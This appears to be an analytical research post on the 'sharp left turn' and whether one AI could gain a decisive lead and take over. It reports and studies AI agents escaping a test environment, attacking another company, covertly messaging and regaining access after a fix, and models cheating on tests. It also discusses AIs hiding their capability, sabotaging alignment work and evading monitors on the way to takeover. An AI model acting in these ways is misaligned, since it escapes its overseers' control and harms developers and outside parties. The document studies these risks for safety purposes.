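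### An escape in July

A cheating rate counts a hard-coded answer and an attack on another company as one incident each. AISI points out that the harm could grow even if the rate stayed the same, because stronger models can find more damaging ways to cheat. In one AISI test, which a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

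In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for a way to cheat on the test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages. According to Rogero, the models had been exploiting an internal software system for over two months, at first to pass messages and later with administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed, then removed the agents' access and fixed the flaws. It continued training, and within days the agents had found another way to use the same system to communicate.

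This comes closest, of all the evidence here, to a small sharp left turn. The agents used their skills on targets nobody had given them, and the limits OpenAI had set did not stop them. But it differs from Soares's prediction. OpenAI was deliberately testing the agents on hacking, so the dangerous ability did not appear unexpectedly in an unrelated field. The agents also seem to have been pursuing a high score, which training had rewarded, so they need not have developed a new aim. And people did notice and intervene, although they were slow and their first fix failed.

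### How much good results can reassure

Soares had said in advance that good scores before the turn wouldn't reassure him, because systems with sound goals and systems with shallow habits behave alike until they can get away with disobedience. On this view, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent is roughly what he would have expected whether the model had sound goals or only shallow habits.

Bad behaviour in today's models can still be evidence for his view. In the earlier illustrative figures, a believer in the turn gives such behaviour a 10 percent chance and a sceptic gives it 5 percent, so seeing it would double the odds of a turn. But many sceptics would have given it more than 5 percent. Someone who expected badly designed rewards to produce cheating would have confidently predicted the 2026 results, so for that person the results are little evidence of a turn.

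In a discussion with Byrnes, one critic argued that if each model is only about 10 percent more capable than the last, methods that work on one will probably work on the next. Developers can also add whatever they find is missing from the training. Such repairs are essential, because if each release had a 99 percent chance of staying aligned and nobody fixed the failures, the chance that 50 releases in a row would stay aligned would be only about 60 percent. The fall in cheating from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is some evidence that developers do make these repairs, but the July escape shows that a repair can fail within days.

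Byrnes, whose *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* ties the danger to how much AIs do without supervision, replied that the critic had the wrong kind of progress in mind. Language models have improved because developers trained them better, but he expects the turn when AIs begin to make open-ended progress by themselves, as humans did. He thinks tests of models that can't do this don't settle the question. But if models are gaining this ability gradually, as the record of 2026 suggests, a good alignment trend across generations already covers the early part of the change and is much stronger evidence.

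Vaid provides a little evidence about the kind of progress Byrnes has in mind, because the agents were building on each other's work. Cheating spread quickly but mostly didn't persist after a new start. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

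The agents solved only a couple of problems each. A more informative experiment would let groups of agents build on their own discoveries for weeks, with hidden checks on their conduct, and repeat this with each new generation of models. If the groups that discovered the most also drifted furthest from their instructions, that would be the first direct support for Soares's third premise. If they discovered a lot and still followed their instructions when they could have got away with ignoring them, Soares would have much less reason to discount the result.

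## Whether a threshold alone would let one system take over

Soares's first premise has an AI threatening the whole world more or less alone. A general, unaligned AI might still be unable to do that, because governments have armies and other companies have AI too. It would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world against all opposition. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, the size of the lead needed depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Domination can also be harder than destruction, because the winner may have to withstand every later attack. An actor that achieved domination could create a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines as a world order with a single decision-maker at the top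 that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

### How self-improvement made small leads decisive

In the toy model of self-improvement, a developer's ability at time t is 4/(2 − t)². Suppose a rival follows the same curve but is always 0.1 units of time behind:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's ability | 1 | 4 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Rival's ability | 0.9 | 3.3 | 44 | 100 | 278 |
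| Ratio | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.25 | 4 | 36 |

The rival stays the same length of time behind the leader, but its ability becomes an ever smaller fraction of the leader's. A lead of 10 percent at the start grows to a factor of 36, and the factor increases without limit as t approaches 2. If ability grew exponentially instead, a fixed delay would always give the same ratio, so a leader that started 10 percent ahead would stay 10 percent ahead. Without strong self-improvement, something else has to make a small lead decisive.

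### Soares on the nearest rival

Soares says he often hears the objection that some larger actor, such as a government, will have a capable AI before a small team has one that can master biotechnology and engineering well enough to kill everyone. The larger actor's AI would be somewhat worse at both, but good enough to stop the small team's AI from taking control of the future.

He answers with the example of human evolution. Natural selection worked continuously on every species, yet humans ended up far ahead of the next best. With machines, they far outperform other animals even at things those animals had long been good at, such as flying fast, flying high and carrying loads. He lists some likely replies, including that culture was a one-time gain, and then declines to argue further.

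The example of humans and chimpanzees shows how much a lead can matter when no rival can close it. Chimpanzees could not catch up by studying human tools, and evolving similar abilities would have taken them a very long time, but an AI company can study a competitor's product and recruit its staff within months. Neanderthals were much closer rivals to modern humans and may also have had cumulative culture. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, which gives Soares's argument some support, but researchers still disagree about how much modern humans contributed to their disappearance.

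### A three-month lead

Suppose that the leading developer is three months ahead and that ability doubles every four months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) contains a very similar figure based on real data. It compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. On METR's time horizons, open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, which Mozilla converts into a ratio of 1.74. When the best closed model had a horizon of about 12 hours, an open-weight model would have had one of about 7 hours. That lead is useful to a customer with long tasks, but it isn't enough to let anyone take over the world.

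A threshold could make the same lead matter much more. If it falls between the two developers, the leader has three months with a kind of ability that no rival has. But this works only if systems cross the threshold in less time than the lead lasts. In the earlier toy model, going from 2 to 98 percent of domains takes about two years, and a three-month lead is only a quarter of a point of ability. With the leader just past the midpoint and the rival just short of it, the result depends on how steep the threshold is:

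| Time to cross the threshold | Domains the leader can handle | Domains the rival can handle |
|---|---|---|
| About two years | 62% | 38% |
| About ten weeks | 99% | 1% |

In the first row, the rival is weaker but could still do much of what the objector expects of it. In the second, the leader is alone for only about three weeks, from when it reaches 98 percent to when the rival reaches 2 percent. So the leader gets the full three months alone only if the threshold is close to a single step.

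### What an AI could do in that time

An AI system might need very little time to think. Yudkowsky once imagined minds running a million times as fast as human ones, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and 250,000 years' thinking in three months. He was illustrating a point about chip design, not predicting such a speed.

Experiments are harder to speed up than thinking. Suppose a new technology needs 20 rounds of work, each with a week of planning and a week in the laboratory. People would take 40 weeks. An AI that planned instantly would still take 20, which is longer than the 13 weeks it has, so it would have to run experiments in parallel or get by with fewer of them. Yudkowsky expected sceptics to fall back, after AlphaGo Zero, on the argument that even a very fast thinker can learn many facts about the world only slowly. He called that a "world-wrecking assumption", meaning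 that the world ends if it is false. Nobody knows how far good judgment can replace experiments, and the answer probably differs a lot between fields.

Manufacturing takes time too. A new chip factory takes years to build, so for three months the AI would have to work with existing hardware, most of which other people control. Yudkowsky uses the atomic bomb as an example of an invention with no slightly worse version a year earlier. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and did not take over the world. It didn't try to, and an unaligned AI might be less restrained. But the United States also had only a few bombs in the first year, and an AI with a new weapon would have to produce it in quantity too.

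A system could hack, persuade people and copy itself without a laboratory or factory. OpenAI's agents exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months in 2026 before a crash revealed what they were doing, so three months could be enough for a much more capable system to spread widely and acquire money and computing power. It would still have to use these gains to take control before its rivals crossed the threshold, either by sabotaging them or by extending its lead.

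A threshold alone would extend the leader's advantage only until the rival crossed it too. Suppose that crossing the threshold lets an AI double the speed of its developer's research. By the time the rival crosses, three months later, the leader has made six months' worth of progress at the old pace, and its advantage has grown from a factor of 1.7 to about 2.8. The rival's research then doubles in speed as well, and the advantage stops growing. It would keep growing only if each further gain in ability sped up research again, which would be recursive self-improvement.

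Current models do not seem close to this point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story of a possible takeover, in which an AI escapes its developer's control, secretly gathers resources and influence, and disempowers humanity. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, explains in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose AIs that can't improve themselves much for this story. Vast superintelligence arrives only well after people have lost control. Harms was answering the reviewer Clara Collier, who had called an intelligence explosion a key part of MIRI's case and complained that the book barely defends it.

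The story is fiction, so it can't show that an AI would succeed without recursive self-improvement. Success would depend heavily on whether the AI could stay hidden. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon. Its best strategy is to act less intelligent than it is for a year. If a rival AI is three months behind on the same path, it will have an IQ of about 570 when the first reaches 800. Hiding keeps governments and competitors from using the year to prepare, but it doesn't lengthen the first AI's lead, and the rival may have been hiding too.

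Yudkowsky and Soares allow for more than one winner. They write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed militarily. In the online supplement, they say that whether one dominant AI will emerge is "a hard call". According to Harms, Yudkowsky's default guess is still that the first AI through a very fast takeoff could seize everything, but Harms sees no reason why several could not take off in parallel. Whether one system could get far enough ahead to win alone is a separate question from whether people would be safer with several.

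### Competition and copying

Hanson and Christiano both doubt that crossing a threshold of generality would be enough for one system to take over. Hanson still argues that AI needs many components, which companies develop and trade, so no laboratory could pull far ahead alone. Christiano expects cruder versions of any powerful AI to come first, so several companies and governments would have AI of nearly the same strength as it became dangerous. The usual competition between them would then shape the outcome more than any one of them could.

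Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero counted against Hanson, because DeepMind built it without a market of suppliers and made it simpler than its predecessors. He wrote that if nobody else could build one, that was because of Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise. His point about components is fair, but a simple design is also easier for others to copy once they know it works.

Reasoning models are a better test, since they brought the largest jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after the first closed model each open-weight model reached the same score. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, was 130 days behind. That lag goes back to 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI therefore had a public lead of about four months over a model that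 anyone could download, after the closest thing to a threshold in the recent record. It presumably had the method in private for longer, and nobody could have taken over the world with o1-preview. But if a generality threshold came from a similarly simple change in training, rivals might copy it about as quickly.

### Kokotajlo on gradual takeoff

One system might gain a decisive lead without a jump in capability. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project, or one AI, would be able to take over the world.

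He started from military history and borrowed the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate each other. A player who is 400 points ahead wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) ≈ 91 percent

Kokotajlo guessed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points ahead of the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He thought, for example, that the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten everyone in 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster.

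Kokotajlo argued that a project only has to keep more secrets than the next best project, answering the usual objection that it would have to out-invent everybody else combined. Suppose the leader has 11 new ideas a month and the runner-up 10, both keep theirs secret, and everyone else publishes 1,000 a month. The leader produces about 1 percent of the world's ideas, yet its lead over the runner-up grows by one idea every month. He did not expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times as frequent, because the people and institutions would be much the same as before. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

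The example also shows a weakness, because after a year the leader has access to 12,132 ideas and the runner-up to 12,120, a difference of 0.1 percent. That lead would be decisive only if the secret ideas were far more valuable than the public ones, or if ideas sped up the search for further ideas. Kokotajlo mentions the second possibility, which brings self-improvement back into the argument.

Another problem is that leads may get shorter as progress speeds up. If a rival is a year behind at today's pace and everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival needs only about five weeks to cover the same ground. Kokotajlo imagined a lead of a year narrowing to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at his own speed-up of 10 to 100 times, six months would equal 5 to 50 years.

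He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a key argument in the post was "importantly flawed", and recommended leaving the post out of an annual review of the best posts. The historical part still seems useful because it suggests how large a lead would have to be. Three months of progress at 10 to 100 times the old pace equals 2.5 to 25 years at the old pace, which is less than his figure of 30 years.

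### The gaps in late 2026

Three months is roughly what separates the best models from the best that anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Raschka's comparison. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures give longer delays:

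| Measure | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|
| Raschka's comparison, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| METR's time horizons, according to Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity measure, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The longer figures matter more here, since an AI trying to take over would rely heavily on hacking and face problems nobody had published. If ability doubles every four months, a lead of 8 to 10 months means 4 to 6 times the ability.

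The leader's nearest rival is another large company, though, and the gaps between large companies are much smaller. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini was closer to the leaders in October than at any time since February. Which company leads also depends on the field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Two companies with different strengths might therefore cross a threshold in a different order from their ranking on a general index.

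Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Such short leads make a takeover by one system harder, but they leave whoever crosses a threshold first with little time to make its system safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making it safe would take many years of slower development, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that.

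All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have stronger models that many of their staff don't think they can safely release. This is a little like the future Kokotajlo described, in which leading companies "go quiet" and keep their advances to themselves. A threshold would be most dangerous in this situation, because competitors can't study a model they have never seen and may not know that they need to catch up. Since both companies have such models, neither is necessarily far ahead of the other, but the public scores can't show whether one is.

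Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These would restrain a lead that grows through self-improvement, but could miss a system that crossed a threshold in an ordinary training run. Amodei also wants companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which would make a hidden lead easier to detect. Anthropic has begun working with some. If every leading company gave evaluators this access, they could compare unreleased models across companies and warn others when one company pulled ahead.

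## Whether the case for catastrophe needs a sudden jump

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer base their case for catastrophe on a sudden jump. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die, even if it arrives gradually. Several reviewers replied that without a jump, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that AI might kill everyone.

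### Collier's review and Harms's reply

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argued that the book depends on a fast takeoff and barely defends the idea. Collier herself worries about superintelligent AI. By fast takeoff she means that AI rises rapidly and sharply from below human level to above it on most or all intellectual tasks. She found two sentences about this in the book's introduction.

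Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test", and that hardly anyone solves a difficult technical problem without learning from mistakes. Collier thinks this argument works only if a superintelligence would be so unlike existing systems that studying those systems teaches people nothing about it. If progress is continuous, even fairly fast, she expects people to get more than one attempt. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review, saying that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagreed. She found it very hard to believe, without some radical discontinuity, either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

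She also thought the difference matters for policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to outlaw owning more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Someone who expects gradual progress and several competing AIs might prefer quite different laws and research.

Harms answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* by listing the book's main points and arguing that none of them depends on how fast AI improves. They include the claims that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, that training doesn't reliably make them kind, and that nearly any AI would find power useful.

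To illustrate the claim that there is only one attempt, Harms compared superintelligence to a killer asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, and that experience is relevant, but they still get one attempt because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. Harms therefore thinks that present alignment research is useful but insufficient, and that Collier was wrong to say MIRI considers it irrelevant.

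He accepted that people would benefit from a long period with AI that isn't yet extremely dangerous, and compared it to a role-playing game in which the player gains skill by fighting weak enemies before meeting the boss. Developers may learn something useful if a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, but they still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

### What Collier withdrew and what she kept

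In the comments under Harms's post, Collier agreed that her wording about an intelligence explosion had been inaccurate. She had written drafts that distinguished it from fast takeoff and from discontinuity, then chosen the most extreme version. She still held that the book's argument requires a pretty radical discontinuity between the first AI able to take over and the systems before it. She based this partly on the book's fictional takeover, in which an AI gains the ability to escape overnight. Other commenters disputed how new that ability was.

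Her point about certainty is stronger. She said she would agree with a book that claimed "an unacceptably high chance we might all die". She objected that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that no current plan can work. She thinks gradual progress gives people a good chance of being fine but doesn't guarantee it.

Collier also argued that no particular level of intelligence makes a system able to take over the world, because its success depends on its opponents too. The biologists she consulted doubted that an AI could do the necessary bioengineering without many slow rounds of experiments. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat everyone, and thinks a lot depends on what people and the AIs working with them do while AIs are in that range.

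This is a better objection to Harms than the one in her review. He had defined the danger as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, so any such system could take over by definition. We can't tell from this how far above human level it would have to be, or how many weaker systems would try and fail first.

A later comment, apparently by Harms, conceded that the book gives no argument that doom is certain. The commenter thought it might be easy to predict what a godlike AI with the wrong goals would do, but not how good alignment research will be when somebody first builds one. After that, the two sides mainly disagreed about how large the risk is.

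### Two claims inside "one try"

The "first try" argument claims that a mistake with the first AI able to take over would be irreversible, and that this AI will differ in some important way from every system developers have tested. The first claim alone gives no reason to expect failure. A parachute failure on someone's five-hundredth jump would be irreversible, but the first 499 jumps are good evidence about how that one will go.

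Gradual progress does not undermine the first claim. If AI keeps improving, some release will be the first that could win, even if it is only slightly better than the one before. Bensinger, who had helped Soares with the 2022 post, imagined a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The general's loyalty while he has too few soldiers is little evidence of what he will do when he has enough.

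But gradual progress can weaken the second claim a great deal. Suppose that between today's systems and the first one able to take over, ten new problems arise, and each has a 5 percent chance of defeating the developers' alignment methods. If all ten arrive in one release, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent. If they arrive one release at a time, the result depends on how many failures developers notice and fix before the last release:

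| How the ten problems arrive | Chance that the decisive system is misaligned |
|---|---|
| All in one release | 40% |
| One per release, and developers fix every earlier failure | 5% |
| One per release, and half of the earlier failures stay hidden | 24% |
| One per release, and all the earlier failures stay hidden | 40% |

Gradual progress removes most of the risk in the second row but none of the risk in the last row. The risk depends on whether failures become visible while they are still survivable.

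Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason to expect hidden failures even without a jump in ability. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes their supplement, which distinguishes an AI that people can safely test from the one that matters. The first doesn't see a realistic option of killing everyone, and the second does. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical post, similarly describes the book's core argument as a worry about AIs that have far more power and options than they had in training.

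Such a change affects some failures more than others. Developers have caught AI agents cheating on tests and breaking out of a closed environment because those agents did not wait until they could get away with it. An AI that behaves well until it can win would be much harder to catch. Gradual progress should still produce many systems that have a small chance of success or mistakenly believe they do, and some of them might try and fail. Developers can also stage false opportunities, although a more capable AI is more likely to recognise them.

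Small changes in ability can also hide failures. A commenter replying to Collier imagined an earnest AI whose thoughts a humourless overseer reads for signs of trouble. If the AI becomes slightly more capable, develops a sense of humour and starts to use sarcasm, the overseer may no longer understand its thoughts, and this method of oversight would stop working.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) complained that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first that could end the world. He suspected they were assuming a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans. A change in the AI's options could also explain the break, but the decisive system would then differ from earlier ones in only one respect. Kraus is right that a step-by-step approach could still be valuable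 in that case.

### MacAskill's chain of systems

According to Mowshowitz (2025), in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill also criticised the book for relying on a discontinuity. MacAskill thought Yudkowsky and Soares had skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could put huge amounts of AI labour into alignment research. They would first have to align or control an AI slightly below human level, then use its help to do the same with the next one, and so on. MacAskill has put the risk from AI at roughly 1 to 10 percent, and he favours many partial measures, including ways to slow AI development.

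Mowshowitz replied that Yudkowsky and Soares say very clearly that they don't rely on a discontinuity. He also thinks that even so-called slow progress is remarkably fast, so people will get plenty of warnings but in effect only one try. He accepted that Yudkowsky had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein. AI has spent years between the two, which Mowshowitz considers a major source of hope, though he expects the period to last years rather than decades.

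The book's takeover story also leaves out most of this period. Kraus notes that the fictional AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time it finishes training, and that its developers do no real safety testing before companies start using it. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, as the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed, and Claude has not taken over. This suggests that an AI can do brilliant mathematics well before it can overpower people, although the story was not a forecast.

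Bensinger replied to MacAskill that a gradual takeoff would improve people's chances about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. If companies race ahead, he expects people and AIs below superhuman level to make almost no progress on alignment. The AIs might be as stumped as people are, or confidently wrong. AIs clever enough to do the job would probably also be clever enough to notice that their aims differ from their developers', and might then refuse to help or secretly sabotage the work.

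He also doubted that anyone should count on progress being smooth. Christiano, the best-known advocate of that view, lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, and he had said in 2022 that losing it might raise his probability of a fast takeoff to 50 percent.

MacAskill asked in response how Bensinger could be so confident. If present work is insufficient but still relevant, he said, the question is how much more is needed. Developers might get help from AIs near human level, and might gain time by keeping those AIs under close control or even making deals with them. MacAskill saw no argument that these measures together would still be insufficient.

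MacAskill makes the stronger argument about how confident people should be. Bensinger's argument requires that an AI become dangerous before it becomes useful for alignment research, and nobody has shown that this will happen. Claude Opus 5.5 already chooses machine-learning experiments more efficiently than human experts do on tasks with a clear score, but alignment research often has no such score. Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their supplement, which Kraus quotes, that people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. That seems too strong, since researchers can at least rule out many bad ones. But if it is even partly true, each AI in MacAskill's chain could pass on mistakes that nobody notices.

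### Google DeepMind's bet on continuity

Research plans that improve safety one generation at a time need progress to be smooth in some sense. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) presents a plan for Google DeepMind that relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to these inputs.

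DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, doesn't assume that AI progress will be gradual in calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, ability could rise enormously within months, but research effort would rise too, so progress could still count as continuous. The plan is therefore compatible with a very fast takeoff driven by self-improvement. In that case, Shah and colleagues would expect AI to do most of the safety work too, because people couldn't keep up. A generality threshold would be a bigger problem for the plan, because general ability would jump without a matching jump in inputs such as research effort.

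If progress is approximately continuous, the researchers can test their methods on each generation of models and discover wrong assumptions as they go. They also need to prepare only for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily powerful AI. They can tolerate sudden improvements if these are rare, each affects only a narrow ability, and none takes a model from incapable to reliable in one step.

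Shah and colleagues cite one study that extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another study predicted the average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Shah and colleagues also searched for individual tasks on which models had leapt from chance to above 90 percent. They found only a few, and their examples involved roughly tenfold or larger increases in computing power. They found threshold effects the most compelling argument for a future jump, since a certain level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. But they expect these effects to have minimal impact, because many fields have thresholds and discontinuous progress is still rare.

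This is decent evidence about ordinary abilities, though an error of 20 points can be the difference between usually failing and usually succeeding. The record since then mostly fits their conditions. Reasoning models brought a modest jump, mainly in mathematics and programming. Shah and colleagues also worry that someone outside a company might find a way to get much more out of a model already on sale, suddenly giving every user abilities that nobody has tested for safety. The adapted software that brought GPT-6.2 Astra to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that such gains can be large.

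None of this evidence bears on how an AI will behave when it first has a real chance to take over. DeepMind's plan partly addresses this because it doesn't rely on alignment alone. Its second line of defence is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. If that works, an AI must be more capable to take over, and a misaligned one is more likely to fail in a way that people survive and learn from.

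The plan covers AI that matches or exceeds 99 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future work. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept nearly everything in it and still object that it stops before the real test. Shah and colleagues, much like MacAskill, are betting that the systems they can study along the way will help them write the next plan. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt because they expect the lessons from those systems to fall short. A large, general jump would make the strategy of learning from earlier systems fail. If progress stays smooth and failures stay visible, a long halt would give up many of AI's benefits for a much smaller gain in safety.

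### From central problem to optional premise

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares still say that AI will "probably" cross a threshold and take off, but they write that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to their conclusion. Their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, quickly or slowly.

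In their view, a possible threshold changes how soon people must act. They write that it took hominids millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to travel the rest. Anyone who waits until AI is slightly better than people at every mental task may have very little time left. They also aren't reassured by the size of the change that separated humans from chimpanzees, because the GPT models grew about a thousandfold in four years, if an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right. That is far more than the difference in brain size between the two species.

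They still predict the threshold, as in 2022, but their argument no longer depends on it, just as it had earlier stopped depending on self-improvement. In 2022 Soares called the sharp left turn a central problem that any successful alignment plan would have to solve, and used it to explain why methods that had worked on weaker systems would stop working. They now explain this mostly by arguing that a more capable AI will have options that no earlier AI had.

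The change is smaller than it looks, because parts of the newer argument were there from the start. Yudkowsky's "first critical try" dates from the same month as Soares's post, and Soares never said how fast the turn would be. Krakovna and colleagues had also marked simultaneous and discontinuous gains as optional in August 2022. Since then, the sudden spread of competence that gave the turn its name has become optional too. The claim that alignment won't carry over is still essential, and nearly the whole conclusion now depends on it.

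An argument can drop a premise it doesn't need, but the threshold had made near-certainty easier to defend, because a system that suddenly became general would make most earlier tests uninformative. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, another critical review, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have adopted a broader picture of AI progress but still sound as if they expected a sudden takeoff. That seems fair as a criticism of their confidence. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris called the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the basic risk for a general audience, but he was not persuaded of its thesis. A reader can consistently hold both views if the argument doesn't include a sudden jump.
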